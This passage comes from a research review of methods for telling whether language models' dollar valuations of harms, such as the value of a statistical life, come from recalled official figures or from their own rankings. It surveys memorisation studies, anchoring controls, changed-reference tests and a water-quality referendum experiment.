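The main obstacle is that the two predictors in the regression are correlated. Official values such as the VSL rest on wage studies and surveys, so things people care about more tend to have higher published prices. A model's ranking probably reflects human preferences too, since people wrote the text it learned from.

Horton and colleagues describe two ways a model learns about people. It learns from published research, with its theories and estimates, and from ordinary writing, in which people haggle, complain, review purchases and explain their decisions. From the ordinary writing, a model could learn roughly how much people give up for safety, and so give a figure close to an official value it had never read.

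In this invented example, a researcher has rank scores and published prices for six harms and uses base-10 logarithms. In the recall column, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. In the value-ordering column, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. In the last column, all three are 0.5.

| Harm | Rank score | Published price | Price from recall | Price from a value ordering | Price from an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
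| A | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | 2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| C | 3 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| D | 4 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| E | 4 | $100 | $100 | $100,000 | $3,162 |
| F | 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $3,162 |

Harms A to D can't distinguish the explanations because the logarithm of each harm's published price is exactly 1 more than its rank score. All three versions of the equation fit them perfectly, and adding more harms with the same relationship would not help. Harms E and F do distinguish the explanations. The model ranks E as bad as D, but E's published price is only $100. If the model answers $100, it is following the published price, and if it answers $100,000, it is following its ranking.

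Real predictors are rarely perfectly correlated, but a strong correlation still makes their separate effects hard to estimate. With two predictors, the variance of each estimated coefficient is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between them. At r = 0.95 that is about 10, so the researcher needs roughly ten times as many goods to get the same precision as with uncorrelated predictors. Looking for goods like E and F takes much less work.

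Recall and valuation predict different answers for goods whose published prices conflict with a model's ranking of them. For example, brokers' price for a record on a US service member is 12 cents, and the official figure for an hour of a lawyer's time is $149.16. A model might well rank the sale of someone's private records as worse than an hour of a lawyer's time, even though the published price of the hour is more than a thousand times higher. Good test cases are goods whose published price depends mostly on production costs, bargaining or legislation, such as brokers' records, statutory damages and fines divided by the number of victims.

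If a published price is absurd enough, a model may recall it but reject it as irrelevant. That would show that the model can reject a reference price that looks wrong, but not that it ignores plausible ones, such as the VSL.

### Checking what the model remembers

The most direct test is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the published figure is. The conversation has to be separate because otherwise the figure would already be in the context when the model is asked for a valuation. In their version of this test, Gao and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on the day after it announced a $765 million US government loan, the model gave "up"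 a probability of about 0.9999. On average, the measure fell to nearly zero for dates after the model's training data ended, which is strong evidence that it reflects recall rather than a general willingness to guess.

A researcher could likewise ask what value of a statistical life the Department of Transportation uses for 2025, and allow the model to answer "unknown". A correct answer would show that the figure was available to the model, but not that the model used it. Horton and colleagues ran several models through a well-known experiment in which one player divides money between two people. The study was almost certainly in the models' training data, yet without further instructions their choices differed considerably from the published human ones. An answer of "unknown" wouldn't be conclusive either, because a model may benefit from having seen a text that it can't reproduce, as Ludwig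 and colleagues point out.

Comparing how well a model recalls the published figures for different goods is more informative. If its prices are closest to the figures it recalls best, recall is a natural explanation. But those figures tend to be for the most discussed goods, and the model's training data will also contain more about what people think those goods are worth, so valuation could produce the same pattern.

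Another test, for quotation, is whether the answer matches a particular vintage of an official figure. The strength of this evidence depends on how distinctive the figure is. The Department of Transportation's series contains 14 values between $9.1 million and $14.2 million, a range with only 52 possible answers to one decimal place. A model picking one of those 52 at random would match a vintage 27 per cent of the time. One exact match therefore favours quotation over a random pick by less than four to one, and counting matches to other agencies' figures weakens the evidence further. A match to $149.16 is far more convincing. A match to an outdated vintage is also good evidence when the question asked for a current value.

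For a few models, researchers can search the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes an answer from one of the open OLMo models and finds, within seconds, every passage of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. Finding "$14.2 million" in an agency's guidance would confirm that the model had the chance to learn the figure, but not that the model used it. In Ruis and colleagues' maths problems, the answers were sometimes present in the documents and still had little influence. A short number such as 142 will also match many documents about something else.

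A search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The system did poorly on passages longer than about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), because each new name broke the passage into fragments that many documents shared. A dollar figure may appear as "$14.2 million", "14,200,000" or "14.2m", and a search for one form will miss the others, as well as any computed price.

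Ruis and colleagues' method of estimating influence is better suited to the question because it looks for documents that changed the answer, not only documents that contain it. But ranking all the training text for one question would take about as much computing as the original training, so they used a sample, which means the method would miss any source outside it.

### Changing the description, the good or the format

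If a technical label triggers a remembered figure, removing the label should change the price. A researcher can test this by describing a guardrail that would prevent about one death among 100,000 drivers, without mentioning "mortality risk" or "statistical life". Alexander and Kling similarly left the published name of the pollution scale out of their water-quality survey, so that the model would be less likely to recognise the study.

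If the price changes when the label is removed, that suggests the label mattered, though the plainer description may also have conveyed a slightly different good. An unchanged price is weaker evidence, because the model may recall the figure from the description alone. Gao and colleagues warn that models can still draw on memory in subtler ways when names are masked.

Telling a model to disregard what it knows does not reliably prevent recall. Ludwig and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of congressional bills, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore any information from after each bill's date, it still completed 330. With news headlines, the same instruction raised the number of perfect completions from 60 to 73.

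Goods with no published price leave the model no reference price to recall. If the model can price these goods, and the prices follow its ranking of the goods, it has at least one way to price goods that doesn't depend on recall. The researcher can then fit a line through those prices and check whether the model's prices for goods with published prices fall on it. If they are far from the line but close to the published prices, recall is the most likely reason.

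It is hard to be sure that a good has no published price, especially when the training text is secret, and the model may use the price of a similar good. Asked about a new kind of ringing in the ears, it could start from a court award for hearing loss. A more serious problem is that, without a published price, a model might take its scale from whatever number is at hand, as people apparently did in an experiment by Ariely and colleagues. They chose an unpleasant noise because it had no clear market price, played it to students, and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then stated the payment they would require for various lengths of the noise. Those who had first considered 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents wanted about 40.

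Changing the format, currency or country is similar to the approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which tested language models on familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9. A model with a general method should do about as well under the new rules, while one that has learned the usual answers should do worse. Performance fell consistently, which suggests that the models' skill depended at least partly on the usual conditions, though some of the fall could be because base 9 is harder.

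To test prices, a researcher can describe the same American household and ask for the answer in Australian dollars. A model working from a value ordering should convert its $142 at the exchange rate. A model that takes the currency as a cue might instead use Australia's official value of A$5.9 million and answer A$59. The household has to stay the same because moving it to Australia would change its income and prices, which should change the valuation too. Correct conversion doesn't rule out recall, since a model can recall an American figure and convert it.

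Horton and colleagues tried several such variations on a classic survey about whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated it into ten languages, replaced the shovels with other goods such as bread, and asked GPT-4 for versions designed to reverse the result. Models told to answer as left-wing respondents generally judged the price rise more harshly in every version, though some differences between political labels were less clear in the translations. These results are decent evidence that the models weren't just recalling one particular survey, but weaker evidence that they weren't relying on a general association between politics and prices, which they could have read about in any language.

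Any test that changes the format also needs a baseline, because models' answers vary with wording that should make no difference. Alexander and Kling found that two models' answers more than doubled when the models could reason before naming a sum. If changing the currency moves a price by 30 per cent, the researcher needs to know how far an ordinary rewording would have moved it.

### Changing the published figure

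In the changed-reference test, a researcher tells the model that the published figure is different, for example that the Department of Transportation now uses $7.1 million, and checks whether the model's prices and its ranking of harms change. If its price for a 1-in-100,000 risk falls from $142 to $71 while its choices between harms stay the same, the published figure sets the dollar scale and something else determines the ranking.

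If the choices between harms change too, the ranking depends on published figures. In the regression, b would then pick up some of the recall that c is supposed to measure.

A drop in price could also come from anchoring, the tendency to drift towards any number mentioned nearby. The test therefore needs a control in which the same number appears but has nothing to do with the good. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) provide a good template in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They put a sentence about a slot machine showing a certain number before each of 100 factual questions, then compared the answers with those given when a string of X's replaced the number. In all four models, low numbers pulled the estimates down and high numbers pushed them up. The shifts were 14 and 20 per cent of the range of possible answers for one Qwen model, but only 6 and 2 per cent for a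 comparable Llama model. These were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, so each model needs its own control.

In an invented example, the model answers $142 when the prompt has X's in place of a number, $130 when a slot machine shows 7,100,000, and $75 when the official figure is $7.1 million. Anchoring accounts for $12 of the $67 drop, and the other $55 is a response to the number as a published value.

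The size of the change also matters. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) multiplied the correct number in documents by factors from 0.1 to 10 and gave the altered documents to six models. The models adopted the altered number less often the further it was from their own answer. For instance, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of a certain drug at 20 milligrams without a document. It answered 45 when an altered document gave 45, but went back to 20 when the document gave 3 or 300. So a test that cuts the VSL to a tenth may leave the model's price unchanged merely because the new figure is too far from the model's own. Halving the VSL or raising it by half is better, and testing several different changes is better than testing one.

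Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, put the same tendency into a formula, which in simplified form is:

Final log-odds = w × (log-odds before the new figure) + push from the new figure

The odds compare the supplied answer with an alternative, and w is the weight the model gives its earlier view. An ideally rational reasoner would have w = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model at first favours $14.2 million over $7.1 million by 100 to 1, a weight of 0.4 cuts those odds to about 6 to 1 before the new figure has any effect. A model that remembers the official value well may therefore give it up quite easily.

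Kawada and Kellis also found that models often use wrong answers that they correctly reject when asked only to check them. In one set of logic puzzles, models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of such answers. A model could likewise base its price for a risk on a false official figure that it would call false if asked. Movement in the changed-reference test shows that the model will use a figure it has just read, but this is only indirect evidence that the original price came from a figure it had read in training.

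Even a price that moves needs careful interpretation, as a similar test in economics shows. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked three models for economic forecasts, telling them to ignore everything after a date three years in the past. They gave each model the same statistics with either the real date or a date in 2030, and collected 100 forecasts of each kind. A model that followed the instruction should have produced the same spread of forecasts both times, and none did so consistently. But they warn that neither matching nor different forecasts are proof. A model might use information from after the cutoff in both versions and give matching forecasts by chance, or it might react to the date itself, perhaps because 2030 appears often in science fiction. Before drawing conclusions, they checked how sensitive the models were to future dates in general. The equivalent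 check here is to change another official-sounding detail, such as the department's name, and see whether the price still moves.

A price that doesn't move is the hardest result to interpret. The model may have stayed at $142 because its price rests on a value ordering, or because it recalls $14.2 million so strongly that the replacement figure has no effect. Wu and colleagues found that models kept their own answers more often when they were more confident in them, so strong recall can look identical to real independence from the published figure. Asking the model separately for that figure helps to tell them apart. Strong recall is the better explanation if prices hold steady only for goods whose figures the model can state with confidence, while a value ordering becomes more plausible if they hold just as steady for goods whose figures it can't recall.

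## Experiments on how models remember and produce official figures

Economists often test a forecasting method by giving it the data available at some past date, such as 2008, and comparing its forecast with what happened next. A language model's training data may include what happened next, so an accurate forecast could come from memory. Several groups have therefore measured how well models remember official statistics and whether those memories affect their forecasts. None of these experiments covered the value of a statistical life, but unemployment and inflation rates are similar in that government agencies publish them in successive editions, and other documents repeat the old editions long after new ones appear.

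### How accurately models recall economic statistics

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for four US statistics for each quarter back to the 1940s: the unemployment rate, inflation, growth in GDP (the country's total output) and growth in industrial production. The model had no internet access, so it answered from memory. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses more weight, in percentage points.

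| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The improvement may be due to the internet holding more text about recent decades. But the economy was also more volatile before the mid-1980s, as Crane and colleagues point out, and a model that remembered only the general path of a series would make larger errors in volatile times. Differences in volatility also complicate comparisons between the columns. Unemployment moves slowly, so a rough memory gets close to the right figure, while GDP growth can jump from one quarter to the next. The VSL is even smoother than unemployment because it rises a little almost every year, so a model could come close to the official figure with only a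 vague memory of it.

Models can remember recent figures less accurately than older ones. Claude's errors roughly doubled over the year before its training data ended in April 2024, possibly because books and academic papers about a given quarter take months or years to appear. Claude also gave figures for quarters as late as 2027, which smoothly continued the recent trend. It was following the prompt, which told it to estimate when unsure, but a figure that a model states confidently for the latest VSL could also be an extrapolation.

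*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found even better recall in OpenAI's GPT-4o. For January 1990 to September 2023, just before the model's training data ended, its average error was 0.03 percentage points for unemployment, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. For later months, the errors rose to 0.26, 0.38 and 0.95. For the monthly change in the number of Americans on payrolls, GPT-4o's average error was 0.00 per cent over the last nine years before the cutoff and 97 per cent after it.

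The two studies differ most on GDP growth. Crane and colleagues suggest that the choice of model or prompt explains the gap. The gap may also come partly from which figure each study requested. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the earliest published estimate, and for the 2010s Claude also recalled those estimates better than the revised ones.

A near match to an official statistic doesn't prove recall. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. Over six months, GPT-5, the best of the four, tied with Bloomberg's survey of professional economists on the study's main score. No model could have memorised those figures before their release. GPT-4o's payroll figures are better evidence of recall, because nobody could work out the exact monthly changes over nine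 years from general knowledge of the economy.

Recall also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o's average error for Apple's month-end share price was 36 per cent when the prompt gave only the date, and 6 per cent when it also gave the closing prices of the previous two months. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that a failed recall test sets only a lower bound on what a model has stored, because another prompt may bring out more. This is sound, but the Apple result is weak evidence for it, because this month's price can be guessed fairly well from last month's. Similarly, when they gave the model the previous two days' levels of the S&P 500 share index, its average error was 0.50 per cent before the cutoff and still only 0.64 per cent after it, when recall was impossible. The direction of each day's move is much clearer evidence of memory, since GPT-4o got it right 81 per cent of the time before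 the cutoff and 54 per cent after it.

### Blends of different editions

Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP growth soon after a quarter ends, and revise it for years as more data arrive. Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first estimate and, in separate conversations, for the fully revised figure. They then worked out which mixture of the two published figures best predicted its answers for 1980 to 2019:

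Answer when asked for the revised figure ≈ 0.41 × first estimate + 0.59 × revised figure

Answer when asked for the first estimate ≈ 0.66 × first estimate + 0.34 × revised figure

If the first estimate for a quarter was 2 per cent and the revised figure is 3 per cent, the formulas predict an answer of about 2.6 per cent when a model is asked for the revised figure and 2.3 per cent when it is asked for the first estimate. Asking for a particular figure moved the answer towards it, but the other figure still had a considerable influence. Crane and colleagues think this happens because much of the training text mentions GDP growth without specifying which version of the figure is meant.

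The 2.6 per cent is an average of ten answers. Claude may have blended the figures within each answer, writing 2.6 per cent every time, or it may have written 2 per cent in four answers and 3 per cent in the other six.

Claude may also have mixed neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues told it not to use any data from after the quarter in question, and then checked whether its errors were related to later surprises:

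Error = published growth this quarter − Claude's answer

Surprise = published growth next quarter − growth that professional forecasters had expected

A model that follows the instruction can't know about the surprise, so its answer should be unrelated to it. Yet after Crane and colleagues adjusted for current, past and expected growth, each percentage point of positive surprise went with an answer 0.27 points higher in 1960–1989, and 0.16 points higher from 1990 on, excluding 2020. They call this preliminary, which seems right, because the relationship disappears without those adjustments, and also when the whole period is analysed together with 2020 included. Eliseev and Seleznev add that the test assumes the forecasters made good use of the information they had.

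A recalled VSL may also be a blend, though this is an inference from GDP growth that none of these studies tested. If a model mixes EPA's old $7.4 million and the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million equally, it will answer $10.8 million. That answer matches none of the department's 14 vintages even though it comes entirely from published figures, so the lack of an exact match doesn't rule out recall. An exact match can also mislead, because an equal mix of the department's 2023 and 2025 values, $13.2 million and $14.2 million, is $13.7 million, which is also its 2024 value.

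Asking the same question many times would help show whether the model is reproducing official figures, as long as the answers are examined individually, since an average would hide how they are distributed. If they cluster at $7.4 million and $14.2 million, the model is reproducing one figure or the other. If most of them fall in between, it is either blending figures or not reproducing any.

A model that remembers several vintages of a figure must also identify the current one, and Claude's recall of publication dates was imprecise. Crane and colleagues took 13 monthly indicators and, for every day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014, asked Claude which month's figure was the latest available. On 20.2 per cent of days, most of Claude's answers for at least one indicator named a figure that had not yet been published. The opposite mistake, naming an old figure when a newer one was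 available, was more common. Telling Claude to name the newer figure whenever it was at least 51 per cent sure made it more accurate about construction spending and less accurate about consumer prices. The same confusion could lead a model to give an outdated VSL even if it was trained on the current one.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 per cent. It was right for 97.6 per cent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 per cent of quarters after. No forecaster gets 98 per cent of such predictions right, so the instruction clearly failed. For quarters after its real training cutoff, GPT-4o was right only 40 per cent of the time, though that figure is very imprecise because it comes from about half a dozen quarters.

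They also argue that such an instruction would be uninformative even if accuracy had fallen. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and an incorrect one could be a real mistake or the model's imitation of a forecaster of the time, still informed by what it remembers. Without further assumptions, no answer shows whether the model stopped using its memory. The same problem arises if a researcher tells a model to disregard official figures and give its own price for a small risk of death. If it still answers $142, it may have ignored the instruction or reached the same figure independently. If it answers $90, it may have set the official figure aside or started from it and changed the number to look independent.

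Removing names and numbers from the prompt does not reliably solve the problem either. In one case, the researchers masked every name, place, date and figure in the opening of a company's earnings call. GPT-4o still correctly identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018, apparently from remarks about retail backlogs, a large delayed order and a change in tax law.

Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date test looks for memories that survive an instruction, and doesn't require the model to admit to them. It works as follows:

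1. Choose a past date, such as 15 May 2005, and give the model the real statistics for that time: a Federal Reserve interest rate of 3.0 per cent, GDP growth of 3.6 per cent and inflation of 3.5 per cent.
2. Tell the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except those statistics, ask for the interest rate one year ahead, and collect 100 forecasts.
3. Change "today" to 15 February 2030 and relabel the same statistics to match. Leave the 2002 cutoff alone, and collect another 100 forecasts.
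4. Compare the two sets, which should have the same distribution if the model followed the instruction.

They measured the difference between the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70 of the forecasts for 2005 but 30 of those for 2030 are at or below 4 per cent, the gap at that point is 0.4. To test whether chance could produce the observed gap, they shuffled the 200 forecasts into two random groups 10,000 times and counted how often the gap between the groups was at least as large.

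They repeated this for interest rates, inflation and GDP growth on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, using the Chinese models Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A few large gaps will occur by chance in 80 comparisons, so they multiplied the smallest probability by 80, which is a strict correction. All three models still failed on all three variables.

The gaps were widest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. The statistics for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8 per cent, inflation of 3.7 per cent and an interest rate of 1 per cent. The models usually interpreted these numbers as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts when the date was 2008, but put more emphasis on the risk of inflation when it was 2030. DeepSeek's explanations for 2008 often didn't mention any real event of the period and seemed reasonable on their own, so only the comparison with 2030 gave a reason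 to suspect memory. A model's explanation for a dollar value may therefore be a poor guide to the value's source.

The test has other weaknesses. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, so a single fake date in February was a poor match for real dates in May or August. Large differences remained when the researchers matched the months. A second version of the test, which moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, also produced failures in all three models. This version is harder to interpret because a model may legitimately use what it knows about the world in 2005 but has no such knowledge about 2030.

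A similar test could work for valuations, provided that the price shouldn't depend on the date. A researcher could describe the same driver with the same income, ask for an answer in 2025 dollars, and change only the stated date of the conversation from 2012 to 2025. A model that works out the price from the details of the case should give about the same answer both times. If it answers $91 for 2012 and $142 for 2025, it is probably using the date to choose which year's official figure to use.

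### Whether the memory affects the answer

Gao and colleagues use a regression to test whether a model uses what it remembers, comparing its forecasts where recall is strong and where it is weak. In their first task, Llama-3.3-70B read a news headline and classified it as positive, neutral or negative for the company. Each step up in classification predicted a share return 0.21 percentage points higher the next day. Where recall was one standard deviation stronger, the effect grew by 0.067 percentage points, or about a third. In a second task, predicting companies' investment from their earnings calls, the effect grew by about 12 per cent.

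For 2024, after the model's training data ended, the extra effect of stronger recall was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because recall was close to zero for nearly every company that year, which left little variation from which to estimate its effect. Their more persuasive result is that, during the training period, the model's answers to the recall question predicted the next day's returns by themselves, even though the question included no headline.

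Another way to test for recall is to check whether a model's output repeats the errors in its memory. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, used a language model to simulate households and reproduce official indices of consumer confidence. The model could often work out which period it was in from undated information. But the simulated US index did not repeat the errors the model made when recalling the real one. Its advantage over repeating the previous month's figure was also largest in the months the model couldn't recall. This is good evidence that the results did not come from memory of the index, and it shows that a model doesn't always rely on recall, even when it has read the answers.

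Copied mistakes would be just as useful for studying prices. Suppose a model wrongly states that the Department of Transportation uses $12.9 million for 2025 and, in a separate conversation, prices a 1-in-100,000 risk at $129, which implies the same figure. An independent valuation would be unlikely to reproduce that error, so the match would be much stronger evidence of recall than a match to the correct figure, which could reflect what people are willing to pay.

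Wrong memories may also do more harm than missing ones. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They first asked about 1,300 settled events, and a model could either name the outcome it remembered or report that it didn't remember. They then asked for forecasts on 1,350 open questions and matched each question with the ten most similar settled events. Because the open questions had no outcomes yet, they measured a forecast's error as its squared distance from the market's probability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

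Forecasts were worst where the model had misremembered similar events. A model that recalled all ten outcomes wrongly would have an expected error 0.20 higher than one that recalled them all correctly but got some details wrong. A model that remembered none of the outcomes would have an expected error only 0.07 higher than that same baseline. Forecasts were no better when the model also recalled every detail correctly.

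Bhaskara and colleagues call these wrong memories "confident", mostly meaning that the model named an outcome instead of saying it didn't know. The probabilities it gave were often less extreme than when it was right. The study can't show that false memories cause bad forecasts, because thin or misleading training text on a topic could produce both. It also counts distance from the market price as an error, even when the model is right and the market is wrong. Still, the result is a reason to treat a wrong VSL and an "unknown" as different answers in a recall test. A model that reports $7.4 million as today's figure could base its prices on that number, while one that answers "unknown" may need another basis.

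### Leading digits and moral content

Models also have habits with numbers that have nothing to do with remembering a particular one. In many collections of real-world numbers, small leading digits are the most common. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

Share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30 per cent of the numbers in many real-world datasets begin with 1 and under 5 per cent begin with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found this pattern in the training text of the OLMo models. They then gave six other open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of all digits, compared with 10 per cent in the correct answers. The skew was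 much stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer. In one example, a Llama model asked for the last number in a list gave 1.81 instead of 8.26.

Shao and colleagues traced the excess of small digits to a small group of units in the network's later layers that favour particular digits. Disabling some of these units reduced the excess and corrected some of the wrong answers, which shows that they contribute to the errors. The evidence that the excess comes from the training text is less direct, because it rests on the similarity between the digit patterns in the text and in the model's answers, not on training a model with different text.

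The main consequence for valuations is that a model's guesses may look like official figures. The first two digits of all the Department of Transportation's values since 2017 fall between 10 and 14. Under Benford's law, about 18 per cent of numbers start this way, compared with 5.6 per cent if all two-digit beginnings were equally common. A model that knows a VSL is in the tens of millions and otherwise guesses could therefore land in the official range more often than if its guesses were evenly spread. The experiments used small models and arithmetic, so the size of this effect on prices is unknown. The effect is most likely to matter when a model is unsure, since the skew was strongest where the models went wrong.

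Moral content can also affect a valuation. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very good to very bad, then added an irrelevant object to each at four price levels, making 68 sentences. In one set, the narrator donates a kidney and notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. Models rated the economic value of each sentence from −10 (worth close to nothing) to +10 (worth over $1 million).

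The objects' shop prices were almost unrelated to how moral people found the acts, with a correlation of 0.05. But many models gave higher economic ratings when the act was good. The correlation between their economic and moral ratings was 0.73 for the small model Qwen2.5 7B, 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some models made a similar mistake with grammar. Qwen2.5 7B gave a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar, and one about paying for clean water 9.29. The closed models did not make this mistake with grammar.

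Cho and colleagues then identified a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5 7B that separates good acts from bad ones. When they reversed this pattern while the model was rating economic value, the correlation between its ratings and the shop prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral information had evidently been interfering with the model's price judgements.

It is unclear how far this carries over to dollar prices. The models rated whole sentences, and donating a kidney arguably has a high economic value regardless of which watch the nurse is wearing. Some of the correlation may come from models rating the act instead of the object. Cho and colleagues compared the ratings with shop prices but did not give people the same economic rating task, so the study doesn't show whether people also rate the act.

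If the effect extends to dollar prices, a model might price the same leaked medical file differently depending on whether the hospital that lost it sounds kind or negligent. Its answer could then move away from a recalled figure without reflecting a more careful assessment of the harm to the patient. Researchers can check for this by keeping the leak identical and changing only the hospital's conduct.

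## Asking for a sum outright, and asking for a vote instead

Models sometimes name the published figure they are using. One user posted an exchange online in which they asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate the expected cost of four events and then rank them by total harm: one random person dying, a family of five dying, someone using a racial slur that nobody hears, and someone using a slur that one person hears. For the single death, Claude cited the VSL that US agencies use, put it at about $10 million, and added "immeasurable" emotional and social costs. For the family, it multiplied by five and got $50 million. It gave no dollar figure for either slur but still ranked all four events.

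Claude gave dollar figures only for the events that have an official price, and it got the second figure by unit-price scaling. Its ranking also covered two events it hadn't priced, so the ranking can't have come entirely from the dollar figures. A model that recalls its dollar scale and gets its ranking from somewhere else would answer this way. But this was a single conversation, and another run might have priced the slurs. A model's explanation also may not describe how it arrived at a number. The exchange does show that Claude can bring up the VSL when the question mentions only a death.

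In a similar case, the blog post *ChatGPT*, written for engineers who assess hazards at industrial plants, asked ChatGPT what financial loss is equivalent to an injury that keeps a worker off the job. ChatGPT answered $150,000 to $500,000. Asked how it had chosen that range, it cited estimates from the US workplace-safety regulator, workers' compensation claims and insurance data. It also argued that minor injuries cost $10,000 to $50,000 and major ones $500,000 to $5 million, so a moderate injury belongs in between. If that is how ChatGPT got its answer, it took the values for minor and major injuries from published figures and used a ranking to place the moderate one between them. But it explained the range only after giving it, so it may have made up the reasoning.

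No one appears to have published a systematic study that asks models what a life, a privacy breach or a rights violation is worth and compares the answers with official figures. The closest substitute is Alexander and Kling's study of cleaner rivers, which asked some of the same models both for a sum and for a vote.

### A referendum on cleaner rivers

Alexander and Kling took their questions from a survey that Vossler and colleagues, including Kling, published in 2023. The survey asked households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins to vote on policies that would improve local or distant waters. It described water quality on a scale from Level 1, the natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation.

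The models voted on nine scenarios, which combined three improvements with three regions. The first improvement raised all waters by one level, the second raised all waters below Level 3 to Level 3, and the third raised all waters below Level 2 to Level 2. The regions were the household's own watershed (the land that drains into one river system), a watershed of the same size elsewhere, and the whole study region, which contains the home and is about 25 times larger than the watershed. The household would pay the tax every year for five years.

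Six models voted, three from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra) and three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5). Each model voted ten times on every scenario at each combination of ten tax levels and three household incomes ($35,000, $75,000 and $200,000). The models could reason freely before voting. Only two of the 16,200 votes were unreadable.

The most basic test is whether support falls as the tax rises, and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed it. In the first round, which covered the watershed scenarios at an income of $75,000, it voted yes all 600 times, even when the household would pay $3,000 a year, or $15,000 in total, for a watershed elsewhere. At $3,000 a year, GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87 per cent of the time, while Terra did so 8 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 never did. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the watershed was elsewhere, but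 voted yes almost regardless of the tax when it was the household's own.

In the first scope test, bringing waters up to Level 2 should be worth at least as much as bringing them up to Level 3, because it includes everything the Level 3 policy does. Only one comparison violated this, for Haiku at the lowest income, and the difference was small enough to be noise. In the second test, the models valued the household's own watershed at least as highly as the distant one in all 33 comparisons that Alexander and Kling could score. In the third, the whole region should be worth at least as much as the watershed inside it. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every scored comparison, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the watershed in five out of eight. For the Level 3 policy at an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 estimated $919 for the region and $1,620 for the watershed alone.

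Valuations did not fall as income rose in any of the 69 scored comparisons. Some of these comparisons were easy to pass, though, because the highest tax was $3,000. A policy that still had majority support at that level could not score lower than a smaller policy.

The table gives the estimates from the logit curve at an income of $75,000, alongside the average WTP of the people in the original survey. All figures are dollars per year.

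| Improvement | Region | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level better | Own watershed | 1,155 | 1,623 | 316 |
| One level better | Watershed elsewhere | 462 | 925 | 165 |
| One level better | Whole region | 1,463 | 2,066 | 300 |
| At least Level 2 | Own watershed | 1,808 | 3,156 | 492 |
| At least Level 2 | Watershed elsewhere | 651 | 801 | 225 |
| At least Level 2 | Whole region | 1,753 | 3,156 | 463 |
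| At least Level 3 | Own watershed | 1,220 | 1,184 | 217 |
| At least Level 3 | Watershed elsewhere | 485 | 541 | 95 |
| At least Level 3 | Whole region | 1,058 | 1,747 | 207 |

Sonnet 5's estimates average about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. The comparison is approximate, partly because the human figures are in 2021 dollars and average over watersheds of different sizes. But even the closest estimate is 2.8 times the human one, so neither model was simply repeating the survey's published results, which may well have been in its training data. Withholding the scale's published name may have helped prevent recall, although the survey's respondents didn't see the name either.

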